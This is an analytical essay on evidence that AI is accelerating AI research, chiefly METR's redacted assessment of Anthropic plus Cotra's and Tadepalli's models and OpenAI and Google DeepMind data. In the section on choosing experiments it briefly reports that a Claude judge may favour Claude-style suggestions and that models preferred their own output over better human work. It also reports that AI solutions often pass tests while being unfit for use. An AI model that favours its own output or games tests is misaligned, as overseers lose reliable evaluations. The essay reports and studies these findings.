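Any estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development depends on figures that only the AI companies have, such as how much computing power they use for experiments and how good their unreleased models are. In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed many of its figures to METR, which concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check part of the claim about faster improvement, but almost none of the claim that AI caused it.

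### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

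METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

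Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

### Twice as fast, or 1.4 times

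The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. With other choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So "about twice as fast" is a judgement, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

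The result also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models in spring 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A jump could come from a single decision, such as training a larger model, and wouldn't necessarily happen again. A faster rate is better evidence that research itself has sped up. There are probably too few models since October 2025 to tell how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from a faster rate.

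METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is less sure what the scores mean outside benchmarks, because they come from well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of these tests, which is more likely to hide an acceleration than to create a false one.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's August 2026 Risk Report described AI as making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

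The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

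METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both views are tentative, and Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind them.

### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps.

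Better methods are only one source of progress, because companies also train models with more and more compute. Let $w$ be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, and total progress doubles, then the search for better methods has to go $m$ times as fast, where

$$mw + (1-w) = 2, \quad\text{so}\quad m = 1 + \frac{1}{w}$$

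$m$ is 2.5 if methods supplied two thirds of earlier progress, and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra estimates that it is about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need experiment compute to find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace depends on the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to make up the whole difference, so it has to be multiplied by $m^2$, which is between 4 and 9.

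This is enough to start going faster but not to keep going faster, because researchers also use up the easier ideas more quickly. Cotra therefore estimates about 10, but stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower.

The growth equation shows how quickly this last step adds up. Suppose that efficiency and research input had both been tripling every year, that $b$ and $k$ are both 1, and that efficiency now grows twice as fast, or ninefold a year. Research input then has to be 2 times what it would have been on its old path at the start, 2.9 times after four months and 6 times after a year. If labour supplies all of the increase, labour has to be 4, 8 and 36 times its old path at those same points. On these assumptions, Cotra's figure of 10 corresponds to about five months of AI-driven acceleration. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on when AI became the main cause of the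 acceleration, which nobody outside Anthropic can date precisely.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is a very strong claim, because it means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and talking. This helps more than nine extra colleagues would, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

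The agreement offers only weak reassurance, because people are bad at estimating this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because few people took part and partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving even a fourfold speed-up of this kind. But he had also expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so he may have been too sceptical.

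### Tadepalli's extra experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had strong reason to increase it faster. If AI triples what researchers get done, they have three times as many ideas ready to test, so each additional processor becomes more valuable.

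Tadepalli measures research input as $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is experiment compute. If more compute is available at the same price, the best response to a tripling of $L$ is to triple $C$ too. Labour then speeds up research by a factor of $3^{0.55}$, or 1.83, and compute by a factor of $3^{0.45}$, or 1.64, for a combined factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. If METR's 80% is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute for 36%, leaving 20% for everything else.

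The same argument greatly reduces the speed-up that Cotra infers. The table uses Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| How much faster researchers must find better methods | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on its old path | Labour needed if experiment compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
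| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |

Tadepalli's claim that experiment compute rose is an inference from what would have been sensible for Anthropic to do, and isn't based on the company's accounts. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists the evidence and the weak points. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which isn't the same as experiment compute. Some employees told METR that they could now run many more experiments at once, and one of them said the only remaining bottlenecks were compute and ideas.

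The weakest assumption is that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant price. In practice it would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. By Tadepalli's numbers, AI's share would reach 80% if the price of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. That is a steep rise, but not impossible during a chip shortage. In the example with tripled labour, experiment compute would then have grown only by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 3.

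Tadepalli and METR may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had filled the queue of experiments, then AI caused the whole gain, including the part that came from compute. Tadepalli's 44% measures how much AI would have done without the extra compute. This smaller number is more relevant to forecasts, because a company can give every researcher more AI help within weeks but can't triple its chips that quickly, let alone repeatedly.

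Very roughly, METR's central figures imply that AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9). Using Tadepalli's share instead of 80% lowers this to 1.4. If the estimate that includes all developers is right, the two figures fall to 1.3 and 1.2. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is much harder to believe if the pace is 1.2 times the old one than if it is 1.7 times.

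### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code can be long-winded or unnecessary, and passing a test doesn't make it good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

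Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and finds that each researcher's work speeds up more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power, eight times the code doubles output when the power is one third and raises it 2.8 times when the power is one half. But Kwa's colleagues don't all agree with his assumptions, and outsiders can't easily check the one about quality.

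Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

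A 52-fold speedup depends as much on the starting code as on the model, since nobody could speed up well-tuned code that much. AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication code, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The test also gives Claude the goal, the score and the checks, so Claude only has to find ways to make a fixed calculation faster. Still, the test is a convincing measure of how good models have become at that job.

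In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the study is a pilot with a single task. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

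This evidence makes it very likely that AI has sped up the coding and testing of ideas at Anthropic, probably several-fold on suitable tasks. An employee quoted by the company says that "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has less evidence that its models choose good experiments. The best evidence comes from 129 real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

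Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, because they were all tested on the same moments. But a Claude judge may favour the kind of suggestion Claude makes. In Epoch AI's trial, models preferred their own output to better human work.

In another experiment, agents came up with the ideas as well. Anthropic gave them an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which shared their findings with each other, reached 97% after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

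This is a good example of AI producing useful ideas, with the usual limits. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method beat the existing methods in one test, but it didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so it may not be much use to the company.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back for long. Great ideas such as the Transformer are years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only have to choose the direction, each can direct far more work. This is a reasonable account of why progress could speed up a lot without AI having any great ideas, so the speed-up is not by itself evidence that AI is having them.

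### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress as of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and more investment in the organization.

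The company also reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That figure and Anthropic's figure of 80% for code written by Claude could both be true of the same company, because a person can steer a change that an AI writes.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He used the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors, whether or not the process keeps speeding up.

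Both statements could be true, because a company may need AI just to maintain its old pace, as Naam argues, or progress may have sped up after the October figures. But an index the company tracked over time is better evidence than an executive's remark about its newest products. Google DeepMind therefore remains the best counterexample to the idea that AI-written code automatically means faster progress.

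It isn't clear why Anthropic would be so different. The companies use different indexes and may have compared different periods. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, the gap is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic may also be making better use of AI.

### OpenAI's pre-training record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a measure that is closer to the training process, the history of its pre-training loss on unseen text (its own code). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

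This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so progress should slow. The amount of compute, the data or the methods must have changed a lot.

The record doesn't show which of these it was, or whether AI contributed. Predicting code is also a special case, because code has become the most important use of these models, and a company that trains on much more of it could improve faster on this test than on other text. Still, a sevenfold change is too large to dismiss as noise, and it makes it hard to argue that ideas for pre-training, or at least the gains from it, have been running out.

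OpenAI forecasts that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. That wording suggests OpenAI doesn't think the avalanche has started. If it hasn't, most of the fall in 2026 came from something else, perhaps from people working faster with AI's help.

### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were making useful ideas much easier to find, the effect might also show up in public records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the rate of discoveries in three areas before and after the start of 2026. Discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply, and discovery in mathematics had accelerated somewhat. The rate of finding optimizations, meaning faster or more efficient algorithms, showed no clear change in any of seven data series.

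| Public record | What METR found | Part credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by 5 August 2026 | 18 confirmed |
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in all of 2025, 36 by 24 June 2026 | 15 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular progress since September 2025, acceleration unclear | Five contributions, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Latest record 23% faster, not unusual by past standards | The latest record |
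| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, no acceleration | One change, a 0.6% gain in speed |
| Theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices | Tiny improvements since 2010, no acceleration | None |

The optimizations are the most relevant comparison because they most resemble ideas for improving AI. METR found their steady pace puzzling. Optimizations have clear scores and are easy to test, and researchers had already reported that language models could improve on the best known results with little effort.

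METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on looking for security flaws, or models may be better at finding them. The data could also be misleading, especially since AI agents collected it. And companies may be keeping their best optimizations to themselves. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with developing leading language models, so outsiders have had less help from it than Anthropic's own researchers presumably get.

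A count of discoveries can also mislead. In the first half of 2026, the number of published security flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Exploitation often comes later, so the gap may narrow, but many of the additional flaws were probably minor. In cURL, most of the flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating.

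METR's comparison is already somewhat out of date, because it came before the big mathematical results of the autumn and Brunborg's sixfold improvement of the NanoGPT record. One jump like Brunborg's doesn't establish a faster trend, but it would make the NanoGPT series look less steady. As of August, the public record didn't confirm a general acceleration in algorithmic progress. It also couldn't rule one out inside the companies, where researchers have better models, far more compute and no reason to publish.

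### Whose ideas they were

None of these figures shows how many of the ideas came from AI. METR, which came closest to finding out, reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that could lead to such contributions soon. But METR doesn't give separate figures for how much AI helped at each stage of training, and much of what it saw is redacted.

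Remarks by Anthropic's employees suggest that people were still supplying most of the important ideas. The researcher who felt limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code, probably wouldn't have said this if Claude were providing plenty of good ideas. But a few remarks chosen by METR or Anthropic aren't a representative sample, and people may not notice how much a model has influenced ideas they consider their own.

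It can also be hard to say whose idea something was. Suppose a researcher asks a model for ten ways to make training more stable, tests them all overnight and develops the one that works. The model proposed the change, but the researcher chose the problem, and the experiment showed which change worked. METR similarly argues that when a model seems to have made a discovery with no expert help, a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

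A company could get a much better answer by listing the changes that made it into its latest model and tracing who or what first proposed each one. It would also need to know how many other proposals failed, and how much each successful one helped at full scale. Agents' sessions leave written records, which Anthropic has already used to compare Claude's next steps with its researchers'. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not published such a list of changes.
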